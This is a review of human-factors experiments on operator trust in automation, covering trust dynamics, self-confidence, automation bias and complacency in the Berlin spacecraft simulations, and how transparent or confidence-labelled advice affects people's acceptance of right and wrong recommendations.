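### How trust falls and recovers

John Lee and Moray looked at how trust changes from one trial to the next. In an experiment with 18 people, published in 1992, they introduced faults that averaged 15, 20, 30 or 35 percent and coded them from 1 to 4. They then fitted an equation to the ratings, which Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reprint:

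T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.740 × 0.400 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.062 × 0.210 P(t−1)

T is trust on a scale from 1 to 10, F is the fault code (0 if there is no fault) and P is the performance of the operator and automation together, as a percentage of the best possible. The label t means the current trial and t−1 the one before. A little over half of the previous trial's trust carries over, a fault lowers trust and good performance raises it. Working through the equation gives these changes in trust, compared with a run of normal trials:

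| Event | Same trial | One trial later | Two later | Three later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent fault in one trial only | −2.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 30 percent fault that continues | −2.2 | −2.6 | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| Performance 20 points lower in one trial only | −1.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

A brief fault therefore lowers trust mostly at once, while a lasting fault lowers it a little further on each trial. Moray told Raeth and Reising that including trials before the previous one did not improve the model's fit. John Lee (1992) found in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* that the effects of a fault spread over several trials. The two results are consistent because trust on the previous trial already includes what remains of the effects of earlier faults.

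According to Jieun Lee's account of the 1992 experiment, trust began to recover while the fault was still present. In the equation, this can happen only if performance improves, for example because operators learn to compensate for the fault. A lasting gain of 10 points in performance eventually raises trust by about 1.1, slightly more than a lasting 15 percent fault lowers it. So trust in a faulty controller can return to its old level without a repair. An investigator who sees trust recover should check whether the machine or the operator has improved.

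The equation may overstate how fully trust recovers. It always returns trust to its starting point once the fault is gone and performance is back to normal, but by Jieun Lee's account trust did not regain its earlier level. The equation also describes changes in trust better than levels of trust. With no faults and performance steady at 90 percent, it gives a trust of 10.3 on a scale that ends at 10. Raeth and Reising adapted the equation to predict how far combat pilots would trust a decision aid, but they tested their version on an invented mission without any pilots. The researcher Victor Riley warned them that the process simulation ran at a much slower pace than a military flight.

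Later experiments with other tasks suggest that automation's failures lower people's trust more than its successes raise it, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). The paper also points out that two people can report the same trust at one moment even though their trust has been changing in different ways. A single questionnaire at the end of an experiment would not show this difference.

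Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, studied what happens when automation improves, which matters for aids that learn from data during use. In their online experiments, participants saw a computer's recommendation and then judged whether a briefly shown picture had more blue or more orange squares. They made 300 judgments in six blocks and were never told whether they or the computer had been right.

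For 53 of the participants, the computer's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 percent in steps of 10 points, but their trust fell over the experiment. For another 45, accuracy dropped from 100 to 50 percent, and their trust also fell, after a delay. In a second experiment, 49 people used a computer whose accuracy started at 70 percent and reached 100 percent in the fourth block. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off.

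Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that automation should be about 70 percent reliable when people first use it, because trust may not recover from a worse start. But in the first block, people trusted the 70 percent reliable computer less than the other group trusted the 50 percent reliable one, so a bad first impression does not explain the difference well. The two groups also came from separate rounds of recruitment. Participants got no feedback, so they had to judge the computer by their own impression of a difficult picture, whereas most plant operators eventually see some results.

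Higher trust also did not always mean better performance in these experiments. The group that started at 50 percent made fewer errors as the computer improved, although they reported trusting it less, so they probably followed its advice at least some of the time. The group that started at 70 percent trusted it more but gave correct answers only 80 to 85 percent of the time. They could have had a perfect score in the last three blocks by always following the computer, so this was a case of disuse, which could not have been detected from a rising trust rating alone.

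### Trust set against self-confidence

An operator deciding whether to switch to automatic control also has to consider how well they could do the job themselves. John Lee's dissertation centered the theory on this comparison between trust and self-confidence, and he and Moray published the idea in 1994. An operator who rates their trust in the pump controller at 7 out of 10 and their confidence in running the pump by hand at 9 will tend to run it by hand. If their confidence then drops to 5, they will tend to switch to automatic, even though neither the controller nor their trust in it has changed.

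In the second of John Lee's four experiments, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for 61 to 87 percent of the variation in how much people used the three automatic controllers. The third experiment used different faults and gave a similar result. The biases, which matched people's general attitudes to automation, account for part of the 61 to 87 percent, so trust and self-confidence alone explain less than that.

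Trust alone is a poor predictor of who will use automation. Muir and Moray reported a strong link, with operators using the automation they trusted and doing the job by hand when they distrusted it. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected the correlations from this and later research, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Muir and Moray's two correlations between trust and use were −0.16 and 0.71, from six people, and the three from the 1992 experiment were between −0.17 and −0.23. The average over all the studies was about 0.15, so trust accounted for roughly 2 percent of the differences in use. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, likewise conclude that more trusting people do not necessarily depend on automation more.

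These weak correlations are compatible with John Lee's results, because the correlations compare different people, while Lee followed the same people over time. An operator who trusts the controller but enjoys manual control may use the controller less than one who doubts it but finds manual control too hard. Even so, each of them may use it more on days when they trust it more. A plant manager will therefore learn little from a trust questionnaire about which operators over-rely on automation, but a change in one operator's answers could be informative.

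How closely people watch the automation may be a better sign of their trust. Muir and Moray found that people monitored the automation less when they trusted it more, and in John Lee's fourth experiment people looked more often at automation they distrusted. Patton reports an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and visual monitoring. That average combines Muir and Moray's figure with two from a single driving study of 35 people, so it adds little independent support.

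Patton tested the comparison between trust and self-confidence on about 150 students, far more than in any of the pasteurizer experiments. The students matched package barcodes while watching a truck fill up, and had three seconds to dispatch the truck once it was full. An automatic alert, correct 13 times out of 15, could signal when to dispatch it. After trying the task with and without the alert, they chose whether to have it in the next block, once in an easy version of the task and once in a hard one. Students who never chose the alert rated their self-confidence far above their trust in it. The gap was smaller among those who chose it once, and smaller still among those who chose it both times.

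This supports John Lee's idea, with two reservations. Patton collected the ratings only after the block in which the choice applied, so students may have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had chosen. Their self-confidence averaged about 6.4 out of 10 and their trust only 5.4, yet between 55 and 60 percent chose the alert each time, so people evidently do not switch at the point where trust and self-confidence are equal. Choosing the alert had little downside for these students, since they could still watch the truck themselves, whereas an operator who hands a pump over to a controller gives up manual control of it.

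In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) studied whether practice can improve operators' decisions about when to use an AI aid. Participants gathered evidence about how ships were moving, with help from a machine-learning aid. At first they had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid often. When they could decide for themselves, they collected less evidence and used the aid less, but still did better than in trials without it. The researchers see short exposure to good habits as a promising form of training. But they compared aided with unaided trials, so some or all of the gain may have come from the aid rather than the training.

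### What a few students on one plant can show

Small experiments like these are best for studying how a person's trust changes. In the replication, each of the nine students rated the pump after 36 runs, so the researchers could compare the same person's trust with and without a fault. Some people give high ratings to everything, but this doesn't distort a comparison within one person. Repeated faults also let researchers study the timing of a recovery in trust, which would take years in a real plant.

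The experiments are much weaker evidence of how people differ. Lee found a correlation of 0.31 between trust and time in automatic mode and reported it as highly significant. But the calculation treats 324 ratings from nine people as if they came from 324 people. Three of the nine ran the pump only by hand, and three ran it only in automatic mode. With so few people, if one of these groups tended to rate generously, that could produce much of the correlation. Muir and Moray's correlation of 0.71 has the same weakness. If each of their six people counts as one observation, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to nearly 1.

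Researchers also cannot tell from such samples why two experiments gave different results. The students in the replication left the pump in automatic mode 64 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for Muir and Moray's participants about thirty years earlier. Jieun Lee suggests that people have grown used to automation, but also that the students found manual control hard and lacked confidence in it. The difference could also be due to the groups coming from different countries or their plants running at different flow rates.

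Generalizing from the students to operators is harder still. The students knew that nobody could get hurt, and their pay did not depend on their score. Eight of their nine plants had a fault, while an operator may work for months without seeing one. Jieun Lee contrasts the pasteurizer results with research by Balfe and colleagues on professional rail operators, for whom predictability was an important part of trust. She suggests that the risk people perceive may determine which quality matters most. The automation in the simulated plant also acted on its own and gave no advice. The students had to choose whether to run a pump themselves or leave it to the automation, but they never had to judge whether a diagnosis was right.

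## Experiments on following wrong diagnoses

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology had students judge whether a diagnosis was right, a task that the pasteurizer experiments left out. In experiments published between 2006 and 2012, an automated aid usually diagnosed faults correctly but at some point gave a wrong diagnosis. The computer recorded whether each student followed it and what the student had looked at beforehand. In four of these experiments, 51 of 177 students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, and many of them had opened every reading they needed to recognize that it was wrong.

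### The simulated spacecraft

The Berlin microworld, AutoCAMS, simulates a spacecraft's life-support system. The system automatically keeps the cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. A red light then comes on, and the student has to identify the fault and choose the matching repair order from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the student has to control the affected subsystem manually. If the order was wrong, the light stays red and the student has to try again. Students also have to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, so they cannot give the faults their full attention.

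The aid raises the alarm and displays a diagnosis with it. Students can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values. Each reading stays hidden until the student clicks on it and disappears again after 10 seconds, so the computer records every reading the student opens.

To turn this record into a score, the researchers worked out in advance which readings a person needs to confirm each diagnosis. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), the simplest faults need two readings, and those of medium difficulty need three or four. The hardest need two readings and two actions on the system, because two faults look the same until the student intervenes. The checking score is the share of these steps that the student completes before sending the first repair order, so a student who opens three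 of four necessary readings scores 75 percent. The researchers also used a broader score that includes helpful but nonessential readings.

The researchers use a low score as their measure of complacency. The score is better evidence than a trust questionnaire because it records behavior, but it shows only whether a student opened a reading, and the student may not have taken it in.

### Training with failures

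Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether seeing a diagnostic aid fail helps more than only being told that it can. They had 24 students practise with the aid. All of them knew it could fail, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses during practice. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. When the aid was wrong in the main session, 5 of the 24 students (21 percent) followed it, according to Manzey and colleagues.

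Wrong diagnoses in training did not seem to make students watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, therefore tried training in which the alarm sometimes failed but the diagnoses were always right. They excluded one of the 24 students for not following instructions. In one group, the aid missed two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter made sure that the students knew about both. In the other group, the aid caught all ten. Both groups were warned that the aid might fail and told to check the system.

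The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults, which could lead to omission errors, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth, which could lead to a commission error.

Training with missed alarms greatly reduced omission errors at first. Among students who had only received the warning, 80 percent overlooked the first fault that the alarm missed, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen misses in training. The trained students had also opened more readings in the quiet periods before earlier faults, about 19 a minute versus 14. At the second fault that the alarm missed, the error rates were nearly equal, at 22 percent for the warned students and 18 percent for the trained students. The warned students had apparently learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning, although these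 percentages come from only about ten people per group.

The same training made no difference to commission errors. At the last fault, 74 percent of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with similar rates in both groups. The aid had already failed to raise an alarm twice in that session. Students who made one kind of error did not seem more likely to make the other, although an experiment with 23 people would detect only a strong link.

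The students treated the alarm and the diagnosis as separate functions, which Bahner and colleagues consider desirable, citing Lee and See's idea of functional specificity. They had expected distrust to spread from one function to the other, as it did between functions of the same component in Muir and Moray's pasteurizer experiments. Whether this separation is wise depends on how the aid works. If the alarm and the diagnosis use the same sensors, as the alarms and the level display did at Buncefield, a missed alarm is a reason to doubt the next diagnosis.

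Operators therefore need to see each function fail during training. Demonstrating only missed alarms probably does little to prepare a crew for a wrong diagnosis.

### Does it matter how much the aid does?

Manzey and colleagues next compared three versions of the aid with different degrees of automation. One version gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions for the student to carry out, and the most automated version carried out the actions itself once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers assigned 14 engineering students to each version and another 14 to work without an aid. After a block of manual work, the students with an aid used it for three 40-minute blocks. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

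Manzey and colleagues found no significant difference in commission errors between degrees of automation, although earlier research had led them to expect more errors with more automation. The wrong diagnosis misled 6 of the 14 students whose aid only diagnosed, 7 of the 14 whose aid also listed actions, and 5 of the 14 whose aid acted after confirmation. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. Groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate effect of the degree of automation, and researchers have since pooled many experiments to look for one.

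The most automated aid did affect how students worked. Those who used it took about 21 seconds from the alarm to the correct repair order, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two groups, although all three versions gave the same diagnosis. On the hardest faults, they tended to open the necessary readings but skip the actions on the system that would have shown whether the diagnosis was right. In a last block without the aid, they were also slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level stable than at the start, whereas the other two groups had improved. Their ability to diagnose faults did not decline, so in these few hours they got somewhat out of practice only at the part of the job that the aid had taken over completely.

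Students with an aid did better overall than those without, even though the aid misdiagnosed the last of the 19 faults. They got nearly all of the other 18 right, and 24 of the 42 also got the last one right, for an average of about 18.6 correct out of 19. Students without an aid diagnosed about 91 percent correctly in the same three blocks, or 17.3 out of 19 including the last fault. If students always reacted to wrong diagnoses as they did to this one, the aid would increase the number of correct diagnoses as long as it was wrong less than about one time in five. The comparison changes if the aid tends to be wrong about the most dangerous faults.

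### The first failure and the second

A first-failure effect occurs when people respond worst to the first failure of an aid that has seemed reliable. To measure it, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), had 88 engineering students use the most automated version of the aid. For half of them, the first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before the wrong one that ended the session. The researchers told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, so that nobody would anticipate the end.

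| Earlier wrong diagnosis? | Correct diagnoses before the final one | Followed the final wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No | 5 | 6 of 22 |
| No | 20 | 3 of 22 |
| Yes | 5 | 0 of 22 |
| Yes | 20 | 2 of 22 |

In total, 9 of 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis when it was the first they had seen, and 2 of 44 did when it was the second. If seeing an earlier wrong diagnosis made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty, so this evidence alone is suggestive but not strong. It agrees with the result of Bahner, Hüper and Manzey.

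The length of the run of correct diagnoses had no clear effect. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses followed the wrong one no more often than those who had seen 5, although trust did rise while the aid was right. Reichenbach and colleagues had expected learned carelessness, in which good advice raises trust, people check less, nothing bad happens, and they check less still. Manzey and colleagues suggest that carelessness may take longer than two hours to develop, since such effects usually take months or years outside the laboratory.

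Students' trust dropped sharply after an early wrong diagnosis and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But the students who had met the early failure kept checking more throughout, opening 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 percent among those who had not. They did not take significantly longer. An instructor who looked only at trust ratings would have thought the effect of the early failure had worn off.

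The experiment does not show why an early failure helps. The students may have become more careful, or they may have learned what a mismatch between a diagnosis and the readings looks like. An instructor could teach students to recognize a mismatch by showing examples, without having the aid fail unexpectedly.

### Students who had checked

Many students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings that contradicted it. Researchers reported the numbers in three of the experiments:

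| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Had opened everything necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms in training | 17 of 23 | about 3 |
| Three versions of the aid | 18 of 42 | 11 |
| First or second failure | 11 of 88 | 5 |

About 19 of these 46 students had made a complete check, so requiring operators to look at the readings before accepting a diagnosis would not have prevented these errors.

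Manzey and colleagues found evidence that the misled students had overlooked the contradiction, rather than noticed it and sided with the aid. They looked at how long the students in the 42-person experiment spent on each reading. While the aid was right, those who would later be misled spent as long as those who would not. At the wrong diagnosis, the students who caught the error slowed down markedly, and the others continued at their usual pace.

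In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings showed. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 6 had not opened all the readings they needed. Another 4 had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 failed to recall all the necessary readings.

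The researchers call this "looking but not seeing". Three of the four students said that a nitrogen flow had been much too low was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right. They may have failed to take in the number, or they may have read it correctly but later remembered a number that fitted the diagnosis they had accepted. A questionnaire given after the decision cannot distinguish the two. The timing data make the first more likely, since a student who had noticed a contradiction would probably have paused over it.

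### Complacency and automation bias as problems of attention

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s for using an aid's output instead of looking for information and thinking it through. It covers both omission and commission errors. Researchers used to study it separately from complacency, which they associated with monitoring an automatic process rather than with taking advice. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the two together and argued that both depend largely on attention. In their account, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one, and the operator attends to the manual tasks because the automated one seems to be going well. They see most automation bias as the same withdrawal of attention by someone using a decision aid.

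The experiment with 88 students supports the part about attention. In ten of the 11 errors, the student had not opened a reading or could not report it correctly, and in the other the student deliberately chose to believe the aid. The experiment did not test the part about competing tasks, because every student had the same two side jobs. A group without side jobs would have shown whether people catch more wrong diagnoses when they have nothing else to do.

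Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. They write that complacency "cannot be overcome with simple practice" and that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

The Berlin results are consistent with them on instructions, since a warning was not enough to prevent errors. Manzey and colleagues told students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses, but 18 of 42 still followed the wrong one. The warning may have helped somewhat, but none of the experiments included a group without one for comparison. The results are also consistent with them on simple practice, since students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no better prepared for a wrong one than students who had seen 5.

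The claim about training is too strong if it covers training in which people see the aid fail. Such training reduced omission errors from 80 to 18 percent in one experiment, and an earlier wrong diagnosis reduced commission errors from 20 to about 5 percent in another. "Prevented" is still defensible if it means reduced to zero, but 5 percent is about as low as one could expect. In the earlier experiment, one of the 14 students who worked without an aid (7 percent) got the critical fault wrong. Some of the errors that remain after an early failure may therefore be ordinary mistakes that the students would also have made without an aid.

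How long the benefit lasts is less clear. In the experiment with 88 students, the two wrong diagnoses came in a single session, at most about two hours apart, whereas a plant operator might go a year between a training exercise and a real wrong diagnosis. The early failure in that experiment also happened in the main session, with no sign that it was an exercise. Operators who know that an instructor made the aid fail in a simulator may not expect it to fail at work.

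### Could it be rational to check less?

Some researchers object to calling these students complacent. Moray, who had worked with Muir on the pasteurizer, and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Even someone who checks each instrument as often as they should will sometimes be looking at another one when a fault appears. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often a person should look and then show that they looked less often.

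The Berlin researchers based their list of necessary readings on Moray and Inagaki's idea. But the list includes everything a person must check to be certain of a diagnosis, and a sensible decision requires fewer readings. If a check is worth making only when its benefit outweighs the effort, a person may do well to skip some readings when an aid is nearly always right.

A rough calculation suggests that checking was hard to justify in the simulated spacecraft if students only wanted to save time. Suppose that a check takes 12 seconds and always catches a wrong diagnosis, and that following a wrong diagnosis wastes two minutes, one on the useless repair and one on finding the real fault. Checking then saves time on average only if the aid is wrong more than 10 percent of the time. After 18 correct diagnoses and no wrong ones, the chance that the next is wrong is 1 in 20 by a common rule of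 thumb. Students who only wanted to save time should therefore have stopped checking, but they still opened more than 90 percent of the necessary readings. In a real spacecraft, a wrong repair could kill people, so a 12-second check would be well worth making. Whether the students checked too little or too much therefore depends on how seriously they took the scenario, which nobody measured.

In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for the clinicians who screen them for cancer. The software reduced errors by some clinicians on some cases and increased errors by others, and it could increase errors even when clinicians said they distrusted it. Alberdi and colleagues also argue that "complacency" is a value judgment that blames the operator and may lead designers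 to the wrong remedy.

Alberdi and colleagues describe several ways this can happen without carelessness. If the software rarely misses a cancer, a clinician correctly learns that an unmarked image is probably healthy and spends less time searching it. The clinician will then miss some of the cancers the software misses. Screening programs can also recall only a limited number of patients for further tests, so clinicians who recall more patients because of the marks may compensate by requiring stronger evidence before recalling a patient for an unmarked area. Finally, false marks take time to examine, which leaves less time for the rest of the image.

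These explanations affect which remedy to choose. If operators miss faults because false alarms take up their time, lectures about over-reliance will not help, and requiring operators to record their own judgment before seeing the aid's may make matters worse by adding work. The examples concern alerts, though, so they explain omission errors better than commission errors. Saving time could explain why a clinician searches an unmarked image less thoroughly, but not why the students opened every reading and took in none of them.

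Those students are the best evidence in the Berlin experiments that something other than a sensible saving of effort was involved. It could be argued in the students' defense that a glance takes less effort than a careful reading and is good enough when the aid is usually right. The timing data partly support this. Until the aid failed, the students who caught the wrong diagnosis had spent no longer on each reading than those who missed it, so the two groups may have differed more in luck than in care. In the training experiment with missed alarms, however, care evidently mattered, because the students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49 percent for those who followed it.

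In some of their checking, people do seem to weigh effort against benefit. In the experiment with three versions of the aid, students gradually stopped opening readings that were helpful but not necessary, and kept opening the necessary ones. They also checked less when checking was harder, completing 97.6 percent of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1 percent for the most complex. Students who weighed effort against benefit would do both, but so would students whose attention was drifting and who dropped the most tiresome steps first.

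One way to separate the two is to calculate the best strategy and compare people with it over time. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation with one automated task, using a cost function to score each way of dividing attention. People with constant, highly reliable automation began with a less efficient strategy than the best one but became more efficient, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. However, this conclusion depends on the cost function. In this model the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a reliable aid needs less checking.

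An experiment could avoid much of this dispute by paying students for results. The researchers would announce how often the aid is wrong and set a fixed price for each reading and a fixed penalty for each wrong repair, so that everyone would know when a check was worthwhile. Students who were sampling rationally would make every worthwhile check, so they would check more when the penalty rose and less when readings became more expensive. Complacent students would go on skipping checks after the penalty had risen. The researchers would also need to test whether students could report the readings they had bought, because a student who buys a reading and doesn't take it in would otherwise seem careful.

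## Laboratory experiments on transparent advice

Checking an aid's advice takes effort, and designers have hoped to reduce that effort by displaying the reasons next to the advice. Researchers have tested this transparency mostly on students, who choose between two plans while an aid recommends one. Students often accept more good advice when they can see the reasoning behind it, but it is much less clear that they reject more bad advice.

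### Seeing into automation and seeing through it

Engineers use "transparency" for two opposite things. In human factors, a transparent system is one whose workings the operator can see, while in remote control and computer networks it is one that users do not notice, so that they seem to be working directly on the task. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call these "seeing-into" and "seeing-through" transparency. To avoid confusion, they recommend the older word "apparency" for the first, although they mostly use "transparency" themselves.

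Seeing-through transparency, where the automation is invisible to the operator, suits some equipment. Electronic stability control in a car corrects a skid without telling the driver, who would gain little from a display about it. Boeing took the same approach with MCAS, software that could push the 737 MAX's nose down. It had no cockpit display and was not mentioned in the flight crew manual. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the pilots struggled against a system they could not understand. Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that designers should display everything, since this would almost certainly overload operators. Operators have to decide whether to act on an advisor's advice, so the advisor cannot be invisible to them. The experiments on advice therefore study transparency that lets operators see into the aid.

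### Three levels of transparency

The best-known model of what to display comes from Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, who published it in 2014. They based it on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is happening, understands what it means and projects what will happen next. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, describes the three corresponding levels of display:

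- Level 1 shows the automation's goals, its current state and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 shows the reasoning behind the proposal.
- Level 3 shows the expected outcome, including the chance of success and any uncertainty.

A display from the University of Western Australia shows what each level adds. The user chooses which of two uninhabited vehicles (aircraft, ground vehicles or boats) to send to search an area. The choice depends on how soon each vehicle would arrive, how hard it is to detect and how much fuel it would burn, and the importance of these three factors changes from mission to mission. Hazards on a vehicle's path, such as thunderstorms, also change its figures. An aid called the Recommender compares the vehicles and offers the better one as Plan A and the other as Plan B.

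In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) give an example in which arrival time has a weight of 20 percent, and detectability and fuel have 40 percent each. At Level 1, the user sees that Plan A is a ground vehicle and Plan B an aircraft, next to a table with larger rows for the more important qualities. Level 2 adds that the ground vehicle is better on time and fuel and the aircraft on detectability, so the user can see that the ground vehicle wins because its advantages carry 60 percent of the weight. Level 3 adds the Recommender's predicted effect of each hazard, such as 14 extra minutes for the aircraft.

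Level 3 also makes the Recommender's errors easier to find. The map shows the true effect of every hazard, so a user who sees 10 minutes on the graph and 14 on the map for the same hazard knows that the Recommender has miscalculated. If the Recommender has overlooked a hazard, that hazard's symbol is missing from the graph. With only the first two levels, the user would have to redo the sum to discover either error.

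Skraaning and colleagues criticize the three-level model for its weak conceptual foundations and ambiguous content. They found that designers had put different things on the same level, even within the laboratory that developed the model. In the Army-linked experiments that Bhaskara describes, for instance, Mercado and colleagues' fullest display added uncertainty to the reasoning but no predicted outcomes. The displays used by Stowers and colleagues and by Selkowitz and colleagues added predicted outcomes before uncertainty, which came as a fourth step. If two such experiments produce different results on the value of Level 3, that may simply be because they tested different displays.

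They also criticized the evidence as thin. Performance and trust had improved in some experiments but not in others, effects on workload were inconsistent, and the few effects on situation awareness were weak. They wanted a baseline condition for comparison and thought it was too early to accept the model as validated. Mercado and colleagues' results suggest that most of the benefit may come from Level 2. According to Bhaskara, showing the reasoning raised correct use of the aid's good advice by 11 percentage points, to 87 percent, and adding uncertainty raised it only to 89 percent.

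### Reliable and unreliable aids

Most of the Western Australian experiments came after this criticism, and they have the advantage of using nearly the same task. Gegoff and colleagues asked whether transparency can correct both disuse of an unreliable aid and misuse of a reliable one. Their 193 participants, students and local residents, each completed 120 missions. The Recommender was reliable on 65 percent of missions for some participants and 90 percent for others. In each group, about half saw the first two levels and the rest saw all three.

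Participants also had to judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate, because it sometimes made a small error that did not change the best plan. They scored a hit only if they accepted a correct recommendation and judged its information correctly. People who saw all three levels had a hit rate of 94 percent, compared with 88 percent for those who saw two. They also made correct decisions faster, taking 13.5 seconds rather than 18. The hit rate was lower for the unreliable aid than for the reliable one among people who saw two levels, but not among those who saw three. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevented disuse.

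Their strict definition of a hit makes this less certain. A participant who accepted a good recommendation but misjudged its information did not score a hit, even though accepting good advice is not disuse. Since Level 3 makes errors in the information easy to see, part of the improvement may come from spotting errors better rather than from accepting good advice more often.

Transparency did not prevent misuse. People who saw all three levels rejected 76 percent of the unreliable aid's wrong recommendations but only 65 percent of the reliable aid's. Those who saw two levels from the reliable aid rejected about as many, 67 percent, even though the full display should have made errors much easier to find. The rates for the reliable aid are rough because it gave at most 12 wrong recommendations in 120 missions.

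Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people examined the display less closely because the aid was usually right, but they could not tell whether people had failed to look or had looked without understanding. The Berlin experimenters' method of hiding each reading until the student clicks on it would help distinguish the two. The trust ratings fit the suspicion. They averaged 3.1 out of 5 for the reliable aid and 2.3 for the less reliable one, and the extra detail made no difference to them.

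Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, directly measured how often people checked an automated aid's advice. Participants could check it with a calculator but lost money each time they did, and some decisions had more money at stake than others. This is close to the paid experiment that could show whether people who skip checks are complacent or sensibly saving effort. When more was at stake, people checked more often and were more likely to reject wrong advice, so their checking was at least partly a sensible response to the stakes.

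More transparency led people to check less but did not make their decisions more accurate. Loft and colleagues consider the reduced checking a benefit because people did equally well with less work. But in a plant, an operator who checks less because a display looks thorough will depend on it more when it contains an error.

The recommendation itself may discourage people from examining the details. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), an experiment from the same university, compared displays with and without a recommendation. Participants chose faster and more accurately when they had one, but were worse at telling whether the information on the screen was accurate. However, removing the recommendation would not be a good remedy, because the extra information significantly improved participants' choices only when a recommendation came with it.

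### Better judgment or more agreement?

Signal detection measures are meant to show whether a new display improves people's judgment or only makes them agree more often. They need careful interpretation because sensitivity and bias can both change when people only accept more good advice. Suppose people accept 88 percent of correct recommendations and 30 percent of wrong ones. Their sensitivity is then 1.7 and their bias is −0.3, a slight lean toward agreeing. If a more transparent display raises acceptance of correct recommendations to 94 percent and leaves acceptance of wrong ones at 30 percent, sensitivity rises to 2.1 and bias moves to −0.5.

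The Western Australian research shows roughly this pattern. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six of the group's experiments that compared a Level 1 display with one that had all three levels. With the fuller display, people accepted more correct advice, had higher sensitivity and leaned more toward agreeing. They also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more, but they did not reject more of the wrong advice. They made fewer mistakes overall because they rejected correct advice less often (disuse), whereas a plant manager is likely to worry most about wrong advice that someone accepted.

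In the first of two new experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, only the tendency to agree with the advice clearly changed. The 73 students accepted 88 percent of correct advice with the Level 1 display and 92 percent with the fuller one. Their bias shifted further toward agreeing, from −0.30 to −0.48, while their sensitivity, or ability to tell correct advice from wrong, did not change significantly. These averages imply that they accepted roughly 28 percent of wrong advice with the Level 1 display and 33 percent with the fuller one, although that difference may be due to chance.

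If the difference is real, the fuller display would lead people to accept about three more good recommendations and one more bad one per 100 missions, given that the aid was wrong 20 percent of the time. It would do more harm than good if accepting a bad recommendation were more than about three and a half times as harmful as rejecting a good one.

### Aids that display their confidence

A designer could also display how likely each recommendation is to be right instead of the reasoning behind it. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested this on 131 students, who each completed 200 missions with an aid that was right 75 percent of the time. For about half of the students, each recommendation was labeled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". These students learned in training that the labels meant a 90 and a 60 percent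 chance of being right, respectively.

When a label marked the aid as only somewhat confident, the students took longer and were more likely to reject its advice, whether it was right or wrong. The gains from rejecting wrong advice and the losses from rejecting right advice roughly cancelled out, and students with labels were no more accurate overall than those without. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had also thought that a low-confidence label might prompt people to check the detailed display for an error, so that the two kinds of information would work better together, but they found no sign of this.

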